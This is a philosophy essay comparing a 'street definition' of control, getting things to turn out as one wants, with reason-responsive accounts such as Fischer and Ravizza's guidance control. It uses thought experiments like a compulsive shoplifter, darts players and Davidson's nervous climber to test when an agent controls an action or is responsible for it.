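# The street definition of control and reason-responsive accounts of control

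## What a definition of control has to explain

In the philosophy of action, control is the relation between an agent and whatever is up to that agent, such as a hand movement, a decision, a car or sometimes another person. Philosophers use the notion to separate acting from merely moving, and to say when praise or blame is fair. Shepherd (2014) wrote that a being that cannot control anything is not an agent, and so cannot act intentionally, rationally or responsibly. He also complained that nobody had a general account of control, and that authors tended to describe some qualified kind of it (managerial, executive, cognitive, attentional) while pursuing a topic that interested them more.

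In everyday terms, you control something when you get your way with it. More precisely, under the street definition, an agent controls a thing to the extent that it turns out as the agent wants because the agent wants it so, and would still turn out that way across a range of circumstances. "Street" is used as in "street price", for what people go by in ordinary dealings. On reason-responsive accounts, by contrast, control over conduct is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version, under the name of guidance control.

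The street definition and reason-responsive accounts agree about most everyday actions. A man pouring tea fills the cup because he wants it full, and he would stop if somebody told him the milk was off, so he is in control on either account. The two disagree about cases of compulsion.

Suppose Nora has a compulsion to steal small things from shops and is extremely good at it. She wants a lipstick, so she waits when a guard comes over, shifts her shoulder when the camera turns, and slips the lipstick up her sleeve just as she intended. If she had wanted the nail varnish, she would have got that instead. But no reason against stealing would have stopped her, including her suspended sentence, a friend pleading with her in the aisle, and her own settled opinion that stealing is wrong and stupid. Nora controls the theft on the street definition, and controls it better than most thieves do, but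 she doesn't control it on a reason-responsive account, because she would have stolen whatever the reasons against it.

Nora's case is stipulated, and real compulsions may well leave people more room to resist than hers does. She also waits when the guard approaches, so she does respond to reasons about how to steal. A reason-responsive theorist has to explain why only her failure to respond to reasons about whether to steal should count against her having control.

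### Four questions behind one word

Some of the disagreement may arise because people use "control" to settle at least four different questions, and a definition that works well for one can look silly for another.

Sometimes we want to know whether someone acted at all, such as whether a man raised his arm to vote or it flew up in a spasm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the standard conception ties action to intention, and the standard theory explains intentional action by its causes, which are the agent's own mental states and events. This fits the street definition, which also traces what happened back to what the agent wanted. In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl connects intentional action to reasons as well, holding that intentional actions are reasons-responsive and that whoever acts intentionally acts for some set of reasons. Nora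 meets this condition, since she does one thing after another for a reason, all the way to the exit. But she lacks the further ability to be moved by the reasons on the other side, which acting for reasons doesn't require.

The encyclopedia entry also allows that beings incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency. If they do, and if Shepherd is right that there is no agency without control, then some control exists where nobody forms an intention, let alone weighs a reason. A spider crossing its web may be an example. This is awkward for anyone who offers reason-responsiveness as a definition of all control, but much less so for someone who offers it only as an account of the control that matters for blame, which is what most of its defenders care about.

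A definition of control also has to explain skill. Stephen Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, distinguishes three respects in which control over an object comes in degrees: effectiveness, fineness and extent. In his example, a tightrope walker is effective because he reliably produces the action, his movements are fine, and his control has a large extent because he settles many facts about his body and the rope. The three can vary separately. A light switch gives me very reliable control over a lamp, but the control is coarse (on or off) and extends to a single feature of the lamp. A learner on the violin affects many features of the sound, but none of them reliably. Nora scores well on all three, as would a first-rate forger. None of these measures depends on whether the performer could have seen a reason to stop, so questions of skill favor the street definition.

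A court asks whether a man was in control of himself in order to decide whether he is responsible. Orthodox Anglo-American criminal theory makes responsibility for a crime depend on a voluntary act. Some legal theories instead hold that punishment is unjust unless the crime came from the accused person's conduct as a practically rational agent. The choice between these requirements matters for Nora. Her hand moved because she willed it to, so she performed a voluntary act by any ordinary test. Whether she stole as a rational agent is far less clear, and a reason-responsive theorist would probably say that she did not.

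People also use "control" to say who is in charge. When one pilot hands the aircraft over to another, both say so aloud to make clear who is flying. A parent company can control a subsidiary, and a militia can control a road. Control in such cases depends on whose wishes prevail when wishes conflict, and sometimes on who has the authority. These can differ, since a sleeping captain is still in command while the first officer steers. We can say that the militia controls the road without knowing how well it responds to moral reasons.

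The street definition and the reason-responsive accounts give conflicting answers to at least one question, that of responsibility. The street definition has long been applied to responsibility as well as to skill and command. Hobbes took a free man to be someone whom nothing hinders from doing what he has a will to do, and by that standard nothing is missing in Nora's case. It may still turn out that the street definition is right for skill and command and the reason-responsive accounts are right for responsibility.

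### Having control, exercising it, and what it is control over

A person can have control without using it. Someone sitting beside a radio has control over the volume all evening, but may use that control only twice. The street definition covers both having control and using it. It requires that a thing turns out as the agent wants because she wants it to, which describes using control, and that this would also happen in other circumstances, which describes having it. Reason-responsive accounts start from an ability, so they are primarily about having control.

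This matters for blame. Paul is in the shop next to Nora and takes the same kind of lipstick with the same movements, because he wants it for nothing. He would have put it back if a policeman had walked in, and on a better day he would have put it back at the thought that the shop assistant might have to pay for it. On a reason-responsive account, Paul had control over what he did and used it badly, whereas Nora lacked the relevant kind of control. The account needs this distinction between having control and using it well. If control consisted in actually doing what the reasons favour, nobody who did wrong would be in control of doing it, and we would have to excuse the people we most want to blame, who see perfectly well why they should stop and carry on anyway.

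Control over what one does is also different from control over the results. In an example philosophers sometimes use, a woman presses a button that makes a machine flash either red or green, with equal probability. She controls whether she presses the button and, if the machine is working, whether it flashes, but not which colour it flashes. Even if she hopes for green and gets it, she does not control the colour, because her hope did not make the light green.

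The street definition is more economical here, because the same words cover the pressing, the flash and the colour, and give the right result each time. A reason-responsive account of conduct covers only the pressing. The woman may have pressed for excellent reasons, and might have been ready to stop for better ones, but neither fact gives her control over the colour, so the account needs a supplement for outcomes. The word "because" causes a problem for the street definition, though. A wish can bring about its own fulfilment through a freak accident, and few people would call that control. Kearns lists what counts as non-deviant causation (causation that doesn't depend on this sort of fluke) among the questions still to settle.

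### Two kinds of reason

"Reason" is also ambiguous. Suppose Omar cancels a trip because he has read that the trains are on strike. The strike ended yesterday and his father has gone into hospital, but Omar doesn't know either of these things.

The illness of Omar's father is a normative reason for Omar to stay at home because it counts in favour of staying, whether or not it moves him. He doesn't yet know about it. His motivating reason, the consideration for which he actually stays, is the strike, although there is no strike. If a cousin rings to tell him about the illness and he now stays for his father's sake, the illness is both a normative and a motivating reason.

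On reason-responsive accounts, an agent who has control can recognize the normative reasons that bear on her conduct and turn them into motivating ones. She need not do so every time, and defenders of the view disagree about how often she must. Nora's suspended sentence is a strong normative reason to leave the lipstick alone, and she may even know that it is, but she never acts on it.

The street definition does not mention normative reasons, only the agent's wants and what those wants bring about. A defender can reply that people usually want things for reasons, so the definition includes reasons indirectly. This is often true, but Nora's desire to steal did not depend on reasons in the way this reply requires. She would still have wanted to steal if she had discovered that there was no reason to.

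### Why responsibility brings control in

Blaming people for what they can't control seems unfair. If somebody shoves me into a vase, the owner shouldn't be angry with me, and the natural explanation is that I had no control over where I fell. Philosophers generalise this into a control principle: people are morally responsible only for what is within their control. They call apparent exceptions to it moral luck. For example, if two men drive home equally drunk and a child runs out in front of one of them, most of us blame that one more, though neither man controlled where the child was.

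George Sher raised a related difficulty in "Out of Control" (2006). He gave nine cases of agents who, he thought, are uncontroversially responsible for actions they cannot help performing. *In Control* (2014), a reply to Sher, interprets him as holding that these agents have partial control because their actions flow from their characters. It argues that flowing from character is not control, but that the agent in each case does exercise morally relevant control in some other way, so the control principle survives.

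Both sides hold the agents responsible but disagree about what counts as control. A defender could protect the control principle from any counterexample by finding some relation between agent and act and calling it control. The principle is therefore only as useful as its definition of control. Nora could be responsible or excused under the same principle, depending on which of the two definitions it uses.

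Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world in the past, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future. It seems to threaten control because nobody has any control over the distant past or the laws of nature. If the two together settle what I will do this afternoon, then it seems that I have no control over that either. Philosophers dispute this last step because it assumes that if I have no control over the causes, I have none over anything that follows from them.

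Giving up determinism does not obviously help. Mele (2017) quotes a philosopher who imagines that each choice open to an agent has a fixed objective probability. Which choice she makes on a given occasion then "seems, as far as the agent's direct control goes, a matter of chance", like the red and green light but inside her head. That philosopher appeals to agent causation, the idea that the agent herself, and not merely some event in her, causes the choice. Mele observes that philosophers have said surprisingly little about what direct control is, which makes it hard to tell how much of it chance would take away. I think the comparison with the light is also shaky, because hoping for green does not affect the machine, whereas a person's reasons may well raise the odds of the choice they favour.

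Neither the street definition nor the reason-responsive accounts require determinism to be false. Both depend on what would have happened if the agent's wants or the reasons she faced had been different, and claims about that can be true even if events could only have unfolded one way. For example, it can be true that Paul would have put the lipstick back if a policeman had come in, even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that no policeman would come.

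Neither view supplies a power to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Some philosophers think responsibility requires this power, and Kearns leaves open whether control requires the ability to do otherwise. If those philosophers are right and determinism is true, Paul is no more to blame than Nora. Both thefts had causes and both thieves got what they wanted, so anyone who thinks Paul is more to blame has to find the difference elsewhere.

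## The street definition in its strongest form

The street definition has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. It doesn't specify how wide the range of circumstances has to be or which kinds of "because" count.

Daniel Dennett came close to the street definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will. On his formula, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A driver controls a car because she can make it go left, go right or stop as she likes. Being unable to make it fly doesn't count against her control, because cars don't normally fly. Kelley points out in *A Control Theory of Action* that Dennett also required a controller to have desires, or something like desires, about the states of other things. A landslide can push a car off the road, but it doesn't control the car because it has no desires about where the car should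 be.

The important word in Dennett's formula is "whichever". Suppose a car's steering has jammed hard left, and the driver happens to want to turn left. She gets the turn she wants, and she would get it in rain or snow, tired or fresh. But she doesn't control the car's direction, because the car would still have gone left if she had wanted to go right.

Control also differs from causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Someone flying a drone can see where it is going and correct its course, but a gunner can't redirect a cannonball after firing it. The gunner lacks feedback, which is information about the thing being controlled that arrives in time for the controller to use it. Causes don't need feedback. The distant past helped cause everything we do, but no information about what we do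 travels back to it. So if control requires feedback, the past doesn't control us, even if determinism is true.

Requiring feedback at every moment would go too far, though. Kelley contrasts a leopard, which guides its attack from start to finish, with a frog, which catches a fly with a single flick of the tongue. A good darts player is like the frog. She can't correct the dart after it leaves her hand, but she has a lot of control over where it lands because of feedback from thousands of earlier throws. Most controllers use feedback to acquire control, and to keep it over anything that takes time, but feedback probably isn't part of what control is.

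### Frankfurt's spider and the coasting driver

Harry Frankfurt treated readiness to correct a movement as the mark of action. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that we have to identify actions by whether the agent is guiding the movements while they happen, not by what caused them. He also pointed out that the contrast between acting and merely being moved applies to spiders as well as people. A spider is acting when it walks across the floor, but not when a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern.

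Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends an approach based on Frankfurt's and quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to step in and would be more or less effective if he did. Di Nucci thinks a theory of action needs some passive form of control like this, because defining action in terms of control would be circular if controlling were always something we do.

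The coasting driver also helps explain the "because" in the street definition. His wants don't propel the car, but it keeps rolling at this speed only while he is content with it, since otherwise he would brake. So the car goes as it does because he wants it to, provided "because" can cover what he allows as well as what he brings about.

Frankfurt tried to do without wants as causes, which left his account incomplete. Many bodily processes correct themselves, such as the pupil's adjustment to light, and Frankfurt distinguished movements that the agent guides from movements that some mechanism in the agent guides. Kelley objects that he never fully explained the difference, and suggests that guidance is the agent's own when one of the agent's aims directs it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review of later theories built on Frankfurt's, also finds those theories problematic,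 but recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach to action instead. The street definition already includes the agent's wants, so it can adopt Kelley's suggestion without adding anything.

### Control as a rate of success

"Would still turn out that way across a range of circumstances" is the vaguest part of the street definition. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) offers a way to make it precise. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run. Frankie tells himself to believe, shuts his eyes, swings hard and sends the ball just over the fence. He wanted a home run, and he swung because he wanted one, but hardly anyone would say that he controlled where the ball went. We want to know whether he could do it again, even if the ball came in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles were slightly more tired.

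Shepherd measures an agent's control by a success rate. We hold an intention fixed, choose a large set of circumstances in which the agent has it and tries to carry it out, and count how often the result matches the intention closely enough. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Bill's control is 0.11 if only a bullseye counts as success and 0.82 if landing within five inches counts.

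Shepherd gives three conditions for exercising control on a particular occasion. The agent's behaviour has to match her intention to some degree. That degree has to be within her normal range across comparable circumstances. The causal route from intention to behaviour has to be one that normally produces her successes. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) kept these conditions with some changes. He replaced intentions with "plan-states", a class that may also include desires and urges, and explicitly required that the plan-state be among the causes of the behaviour. The causal route now has to lead to success often enough when the agent takes it.

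Suppose two darts players, Ines and Tom, each aim at the 20 in 100 comparable throws. Ines hits it 80 times and Tom 5 times, so her control over hitting the 20 is 0.80 and his is 0.05. Tom then throws again and hits the 20. The result matches his intention perfectly, and he threw because he wanted that result. But his arm did only what it also does when he misses. According to Shepherd's principle, a closer match makes no difference to how much control someone exercised if it is closer only because of noise, meaning random variation. So Tom exercised no more control in his lucky throw than in his ordinary misses. If only noise separates Ines's misses from her hits, she exercised as much control when she missed as when she hit.

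Shepherd says something similar about an agent who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time. If the same causal route produces her hits and her misses, nothing has gone wrong with that route when she succeeds. She has put herself in a position to succeed, and whether she does then depends on luck.

Even 0.05 may overstate Tom's control. A dartboard has 20 numbered sectors, so if we ignore the bullseye, a player whose darts landed on the board at random would hit the 20 about 5 times in 100 whatever he aimed at. To tell whether Tom's aim makes any difference, we need to know how often he hits the 20 when he aims at something else. Suppose every dart hits a sector, and each player's darts scatter the same way around whichever sector they aim at. Ines misses 20 times in 100, and those misses fall among the 19 other sectors. So when she aims at another sector picked at random, she hits the 20 about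 once in 100 throws (0.20 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.01). Aiming at the 20 raises her chance of hitting it from about 0.01 to 0.80. If Tom's darts land at random, his chance of hitting the 20 is 0.05 whichever sector he aims at.

On this comparison, Ines has a great deal of control over which sector she hits and Tom has none, though he does control whether the dart hits the board or the floor. Kelley similarly points out that an unskilled thrower who hits the bullseye would have hit the ground if he had aimed at it. Kelley is willing to count hitting the bullseye as an action where the threshold for sufficient control is low.

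### Two more formulas

Kearns puts probability directly into the definition. On his formula, an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if the agent's pro-attitudes (wants, intentions and the like) non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. When Ines and Tom hit the 20, the formula gives 0.80 for Ines and 0.05 for Tom, as Shepherd's measure does.

Kearns leaves open what it means to make something probable. In the earlier example, a woman's button makes a machine flash red or green with equal probability. If she presses it in the hope of green, her hope gives green a probability of 0.5, when there would otherwise have been no flash. Read literally, the formula gives her control over the colour to degree 0.5 when the machine flashes green. But green would have been just as likely if she had hoped for red, so Kearns's formula also needs Dennett's "whichever".

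Shepherd doesn't think that every exercise of control has to meet this requirement. John Bishop had proposed that an agent exercises control only if, over a wide enough range, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. Shepherd imagines someone who can carry out one plan in all sorts of conditions but couldn't carry out any slight variation on it. He thinks she can exercise control in carrying out her plan, although he would agree that she doesn't have much control over her behaviour. The street definition is about control over things such as behaviour, cars and darts, so this concession is enough to justify the "whichever" in it.

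Kelley's theory accommodates both Shepherd's requirement and Bishop's. Kelley compares two basketball players. One makes her free throw whether the air is warm or cold, indoors or out, and even when she is a bit more tired. The other can drop the ball straight in, bank it off the backboard or bounce it off the front rim, as she chooses, but only in very precise circumstances. Kelley holds that both players have significant control over their shots, but of different kinds.

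On Kelley's full account, someone controls a movement when three conditions hold. She must aim at it, which means representing it in a positive or to-be-realised way. Her success must not be accidental, meaning that the movement would still have matched her aim if the circumstances or the aim had been slightly different. And her aim must help explain this dependable success, and the rest of the explanation must lie mostly in her own mind and body or in outside mechanisms she is using as means.

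The explanatory condition rules out some cases that meet the other two. If you decide, while digesting lunch, that you want to digest it, digestion will reliably continue, but not because of your decision. Kelley also describes a mind-reading doctor who sees that you intend to kick your leg and, wanting to fulfil your intention, taps your knee with a hammer. He is skilled enough that he would have succeeded despite various obstacles. Your leg goes up as you want, because you want it to, and would have gone up in many other circumstances. Yet the doctor controls the kick and you don't, because you had no idea he was helping. If you had known about him and used his tap as your way of kicking, you would both have controlled it.

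The doctor's case is a counterexample to the street definition as first worded, so the definition needs one more clause. In the strongest form, an agent controls a thing to the extent that, across a suitable range of circumstances, it turns out however she wants because she wants it that way, and her wanting has this effect through her own powers or through means she is using. This form does not require her wants to be responsive to reasons.

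### The nervous climber

Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. In one common version of the case, the climber intends to kill the man by letting go, but the intention so unnerves him that his hand shakes and he loses his grip. The man falls because the climber wanted him to, but the climber doesn't drop him intentionally. Philosophers call this basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the behaviour. In consequential deviance, the chain goes wrong after the behaviour. For example, a gunman misses his victim by a mile, but the shot frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death.

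Di Nucci argues that these cases trouble us because the agents lack control, and that a theory that defines action by its mental causes leaves control out. Shepherd agrees that control is what is missing, but thinks he can explain its absence in causal terms. If the climber were put in the same situation 100 times, his shaking hand might sometimes clench, and he might sometimes lose the rope before he had settled on killing anyone. Shaking would not often lead him to do what he intends, so he did not exercise control when he dropped the man. The case of the pigs fails the same test, because frightened pigs seldom trample the intended victim.

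The test gives odd results when success is very easy. Shepherd describes an angel balanced on the head of a pin so that any movement will make it fall. Its intentions produce random movements. If the angel intends simply to make itself fall, it will succeed every time, through a different movement each time. Shepherd accepts that these falls are not deviant. He adds that a more detailed plan, such as letting go of a rope in a particular way, would be much harder to fulfil by chance.

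Kelley even suggests that Davidson's climber did have a little control over dropping his partner, since he would have lost his nerve in a range of similar circumstances and would have held on if he had intended to. But he lacked the kind of control that intentional action requires. Kelley's fallback, for anyone who finds this hard to accept, is that only the right sort of facts about an agent's mind and body can give him control. The climber would then have had no control, but the fallback still needs an account of which facts are the right sort.

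The case is harder if the climber's hand shakes and the rope slips 95 times out of 100 when he forms this intention. He seems to meet all of Shepherd's conditions, yet his hand is as much out of his control as before. The "whichever" clause explains part of the problem. If he had wanted to let the rope out slowly, or drop it on the count of three, it would have slipped in the same way. He has some control over whether the man falls, but almost none over how or when.

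We shouldn't expect this clause to be very exacting. Scott Sehon, a critic of causal theories, gives the example of a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had been trying for 69 or 71, but he still moved it fast intentionally. Some abilities are coarser still. In an example that Shepherd takes from Erasmus Mayr, one man can wiggle his ears and another can't, though on this occasion the second man's intention to wiggle them happens to make them move. Neither could have wiggled his ears in any other way. Shepherd replies that the first man could do it again much more dependably than the second.

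If we suppose that the second man's fluke works every time, we can no longer give this reply. The street definition then treats the two men alike, which seems right. Someone who finds that his ears wiggle whenever he intends them to has acquired a crude way of wiggling his ears, however strangely it works.

### Degrees, skill, animals and things

On the street definition, control comes in degrees because success rates do. A person's success rate can vary with the circumstances, so there may be no single answer to how much control they have. An amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly everywhere else. A basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws may do much worse with the match at stake and the crowd screaming. Shepherd imagines an agent whose control over reaching some goal is 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across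 a third. He would keep the three figures separate, because an average would hide the reasons for her failures.

Shepherd has two safeguards against giving an agent whatever score we like by choosing convenient circumstances. First, the set of circumstances has to be so large that adding more cases makes no real difference to the result. Second, when we judge a particular act, we have to start from the agent's actual situation and include everything relevant about it. If someone is anxious but well rested, we can't compare him only with other anxious people, or only with other rested ones. We still have to decide how far the circumstances may vary, but claims about what things can do often depend on a choice like this. For example, whether a vase is fragile depends partly on which knocks we have in mind.

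The account also explains aspects of skill other than a steady hand. Shepherd expects a professional darts player to have better plans than an amateur, with more detail about stance, grip and where to direct attention. Since the two players are carrying out different plans, he compares them by their success at a shared goal, such as hitting the triple 20. A better plan gives the professional more control over the dart, as a steadier hand does.

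The street definition applies to animals too, because aims in Kelley's sense don't have to be conscious or put into words. A leopard can control its approach to its prey in much the same sense as a driver controls a car. The definition also covers control over objects, since what turns out as the agent wants can be either her arm or her car.

Shepherd notes that engineers and biologists use "control" similarly, for systems that have goal states and processes that drive them towards those states. He doesn't count every such system as an agent. Kelley thinks it unclear whether a heating system has aims of its own or whether we only talk as if it did. On the street definition, a thermostat controls a room's temperature only if something in the thermostat is enough like a want. Dennett's remark about desires implies the same.

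### Do wants already bring in reasons?

A critic may say that the street definition is already a reason-responsive account, stated in plainer language. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson held that an agent's primary reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude and a belief. If I flip a switch because I want to light up the room and believe that flipping it will do that, the want and the belief together are my reason for flipping it. The street definition appeals to the same states. So on Davidson's view, anyone who gets what she wants by acting on a want and a belief about how to satisfy it has acted for a reason.

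Davidson's primary reasons are motivating reasons, not normative ones. He counted urges and promptings among the pro-attitudes, alongside moral views and aesthetic principles. Nora's urge to have the lipstick, together with her belief that she can get it by slipping it up her sleeve, is a primary reason in his sense. It is her reason for moving her hand, even if no normative reason favours the theft. So a definition can mention the state that moves an agent without requiring her to be sensitive to normative reasons.

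Sehon raises a more technical version of the worry against Jesús Aguilar, who holds that an intentional action must come from a reliable mechanism. Sehon argues that this kind of reliability concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and even with other mental states, so it amounts to sensitivity to her reasons. Shepherd replies that the objection doesn't apply to his own account, because he holds the plan-state fixed in every case he compares. Ines wants the 20 in all 100 throws, and her success rate doesn't depend on whether she would have stopped wanting it for a good reason.

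This exact reply doesn't work for the stronger street definition, because the "whichever" clause requires us to vary what the agent wants. But we can vary a person's wants without saying anything about her reasons for having them. Her reasons may affect what she wants, but the street definition concerns only the effect of her wants on what happens. Nora would have got the nail varnish whether she had wanted it for a good reason, a bad one or none.

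The reply works less well for reasons about means. Nora can get what she wants across a wide range of circumstances only because she responds to reasons about how to steal. A defender could say that guards and cameras give her only information, since a person with no reason to steal has no reason to wait for a good moment to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad aim can give someone reasons to take the means to it. On either view, skilled control over a complicated task involves responding to considerations about how to do it. The street definition therefore leaves out reasons for having an aim more completely than reasons for pursuing it in a particular way.

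Reasons also matter when an agent controls her own decision. Shepherd suggests treating this as another case of control in the service of an intention, here the intention to decide what to do. He draws on Alfred Mele, who thinks that people often form this intention when they are uncertain, and that it prompts them to deliberate. If Ines wants only to reach some decision before lunch, she can succeed by tossing a coin, but if she wants to choose the option with the best reasons behind it, she has to recognise those reasons and act on them. Responding to reasons is then a skill like hitting the 20, and we can measure it using the street definition. But it counts towards her control only because she wants to follow the reasons.

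Reasons might still enter the definition through what the agent wants. Kelley requires that an aim belong to the agent, not to a subsystem within her, and admits that "belonging" is a placeholder for further work. If a want belonged to someone only when she endorsed it, her view of what is worth doing would become part of the definition. Kelley allows that an unwilling addict who buys a drug controls the purchase in one sense, but lacks control in a more substantive sense because he doesn't endorse the desire that moves him. The street definition leaves reasons out only if control in the less substantive sense is enough, in which case even a compulsive want counts as the agent's own.

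## Reason-responsive accounts in their strongest form

Under the street definition, control depends on whether things go as an agent wants, not on whether anything could have changed what she wants. Nora could have stolen nail varnish instead of lipstick, but no reason could have led her not to steal. If control over conduct includes control over which aims one pursues, as well as success in pursuing them, Nora lacked a large part of it.

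A defender of the street definition could apply it one level up, so that an agent controls her aims to the extent that they are the aims she wants to have. Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will works roughly like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism (the view that free will and determinism can both be real), Frankfurt held that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict fails this test and a willing addict passes it. But the drug itself might have caused the willing addict's willingness, so he may have no more control over it than over his craving. A third desire that approves of the second would raise the same problem. Appealing to reasons avoids this regress, because whether something counts against stealing doesn't depend on what Nora wants at any level.

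Losing one's temper gives some everyday support to the idea. In the doctoral thesis *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) describes a man who can't let a perceived slight go, though he knows that nobody meant any harm. He watches his anger escalate, and afterwards he can't explain why he acted as he did. Heering suggests that the man's lack of control just consists in his inability to explain his actions by reasons. But Heering assumes the link between freedom and reasons, and the street definition can also explain the case, because the man probably wanted to drop the subject and failed. A better test would be someone who wanted a quarrel and got exactly the one he wanted.

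Reason-responsive accounts don't have to cover everything that people call control. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) describes guidance control as a distinctive but minimal kind of control that human beings can have and most other animals lack. A leopard's control over its approach to its prey is therefore not a counterexample to these accounts.

### Guidance and regulative control

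*Responsibility and Control* (Fischer 1982) used "control" to mean simply the freedom to do otherwise, and argued in part that responsibility might not require it. This was an awkward way to put the point, because most people think that responsibility requires control of some sort. Fischer and Ravizza later distinguished two kinds of control. Regulative control includes the power to do otherwise. Guidance control, which they first called "actual causal control", is the control an agent shows in what she actually does. *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley 1992), a master's thesis on their work, traces this change.

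In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) illustrates the difference with two cars. In the first, he signals, turns the wheel and steers to the right, but he could have steered to the left, so he has both kinds of control. In the second, he does the same, but the steering has a hidden fault that would have made the car veer to the right in just the same way if he had tried to steer any other way. He never tries, so the fault never affects the car. Fischer writes of this second case, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car's movements." He is still guiding the car, which he wouldn't be doing if a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel, but he has no regulative control over where it goes.

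On the street definition, the second driver doesn't control the car's direction, because the car would have gone right whatever he wanted. So the street definition is more demanding about the car's direction than the reason-responsive account. Fischer claims that the driver has the kind of control that matters for responsibility, and most people would hold him responsible if he had steered into a cyclist on purpose.

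A person can also have regulative control without guidance control. In one of Whiteley's examples, a copilot is turning a plane, and the pilot could override him at any moment. The copilot guides the plane while the pilot leaves her own controls alone, but she could use them to ensure or prevent the turn. Fischer and Ravizza at first thought that responsibility for omissions required regulative control. Suppose a man on a beach sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to swim out, but the child would have drowned before he could reach her. In their view, he might be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save her. Fischer has since developed an account of guidance control that covers omissions too.

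Guidance control is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on physics. Fischer doesn't want our standing as responsible agents to "hang on a thread". He thinks we shouldn't have to give it up if physicists found that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100 per cent rather than 99. He admits that this is a reason to want such a theory, not evidence that it is true. The philosopher Carl Ginet has suggested that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility could accept the core of Fischer's account and add the condition that determinism is false.

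### Why the test applies to the mechanism

The obvious way to test whether someone responds to reasons is to vary the reasons and see what they would do. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, but would gladly have switched to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to. The example then adds a demon, Jerry Garcia, who wants to hear the banjo and will take over Frank's mind if Frank shows any sign of stopping. Frank never does, so Jerry never interferes. Frank seems to play as freely as before, but with Jerry there, he would have kept playing the banjo even if Hendrix had asked him to switch. So if we test Frank as a whole in his actual surroundings, he no longer responds to reasons.

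Fischer tests the mechanism instead. By "mechanism" he means roughly the way the action came about, which need not be a separate thing in the brain. Frank played the banjo through his own ordinary practical reasoning. We hold that kind of reasoning fixed, remove Jerry, and ask what Frank would have done if Hendrix had spoken up. He would have picked up the guitar, so the mechanism is responsive. Removing Jerry is legitimate because manipulation by a demon would have been a different mechanism from the one Frank used.

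Similarly, a smoke detector can be in working order even if somebody is standing beside it, ready to pull out the battery at the first sign of smoke. To check whether it works, we ask what it would do if there were smoke and nobody pulled out the battery. We learn about the actual detector by considering this imaginary situation. Fischer likewise uses facts about what would have happened to describe the process that actually produced an action, not to show that the agent had an alternative.

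### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Whiteley sets out Fischer's two initial standards for how responsive the mechanism must be. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it. Fischer thought strong responsiveness was sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. Paul, the ordinary thief, for example, kept the lipstick despite having sufficient reason to put it back, so his reasoning wasn't strongly responsive, but that hardly excuses him.

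A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible reason for which the agent would do otherwise. In one example, Sam shoots a mayor for contemptible reasons but would have held back if he had believed that bodyguards were waiting to torture him, so his mechanism is weakly responsive. But this standard is too easy to meet. A man who smashes shop windows, and would spare one only if a cat were asleep behind it, meets the standard. Yet a sleeping child would make no difference to him, and he hardly grasps the reasons for leaving windows alone. Whiteley argued that the standard could work if it restricted which reasons count. Fischer and Ravizza gave it up, and in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book, weak responsiveness is only a first approximation.

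They settled on moderate responsiveness, which sets a fairly high standard for recognising reasons and a very low one for acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, go through the definition clause by clause. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there is an understandable pattern of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise. It is weakly reactive if, in at least one of these situations, the agent also does otherwise for that reason. A mechanism with both properties is moderately responsive, provided that some of the reasons the agent can recognise are moral.

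The demand for a pattern rules out recognizing reasons erratically. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, and you would have seen that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. Unless something makes sense of this, you don't understand how a price can be a reason not to buy. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes the definition, which requires the pattern to be understandable to a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs. The pattern doesn't have to match anyone else's values, so a miser and an opera lover can draw the line at very different prices.

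The moral clause excludes an agent who recognises only reasons of self-interest. A shoplifter might notice every guard, camera and price tag but not see that another person's loss is ever a reason against doing something. She would adjust her behaviour expertly but lack guidance control. The clause applies only to recognition, so the reason that would stop an agent need not be moral. A thief who knows that stealing is wrong but would stop only for the police can still have guidance control.

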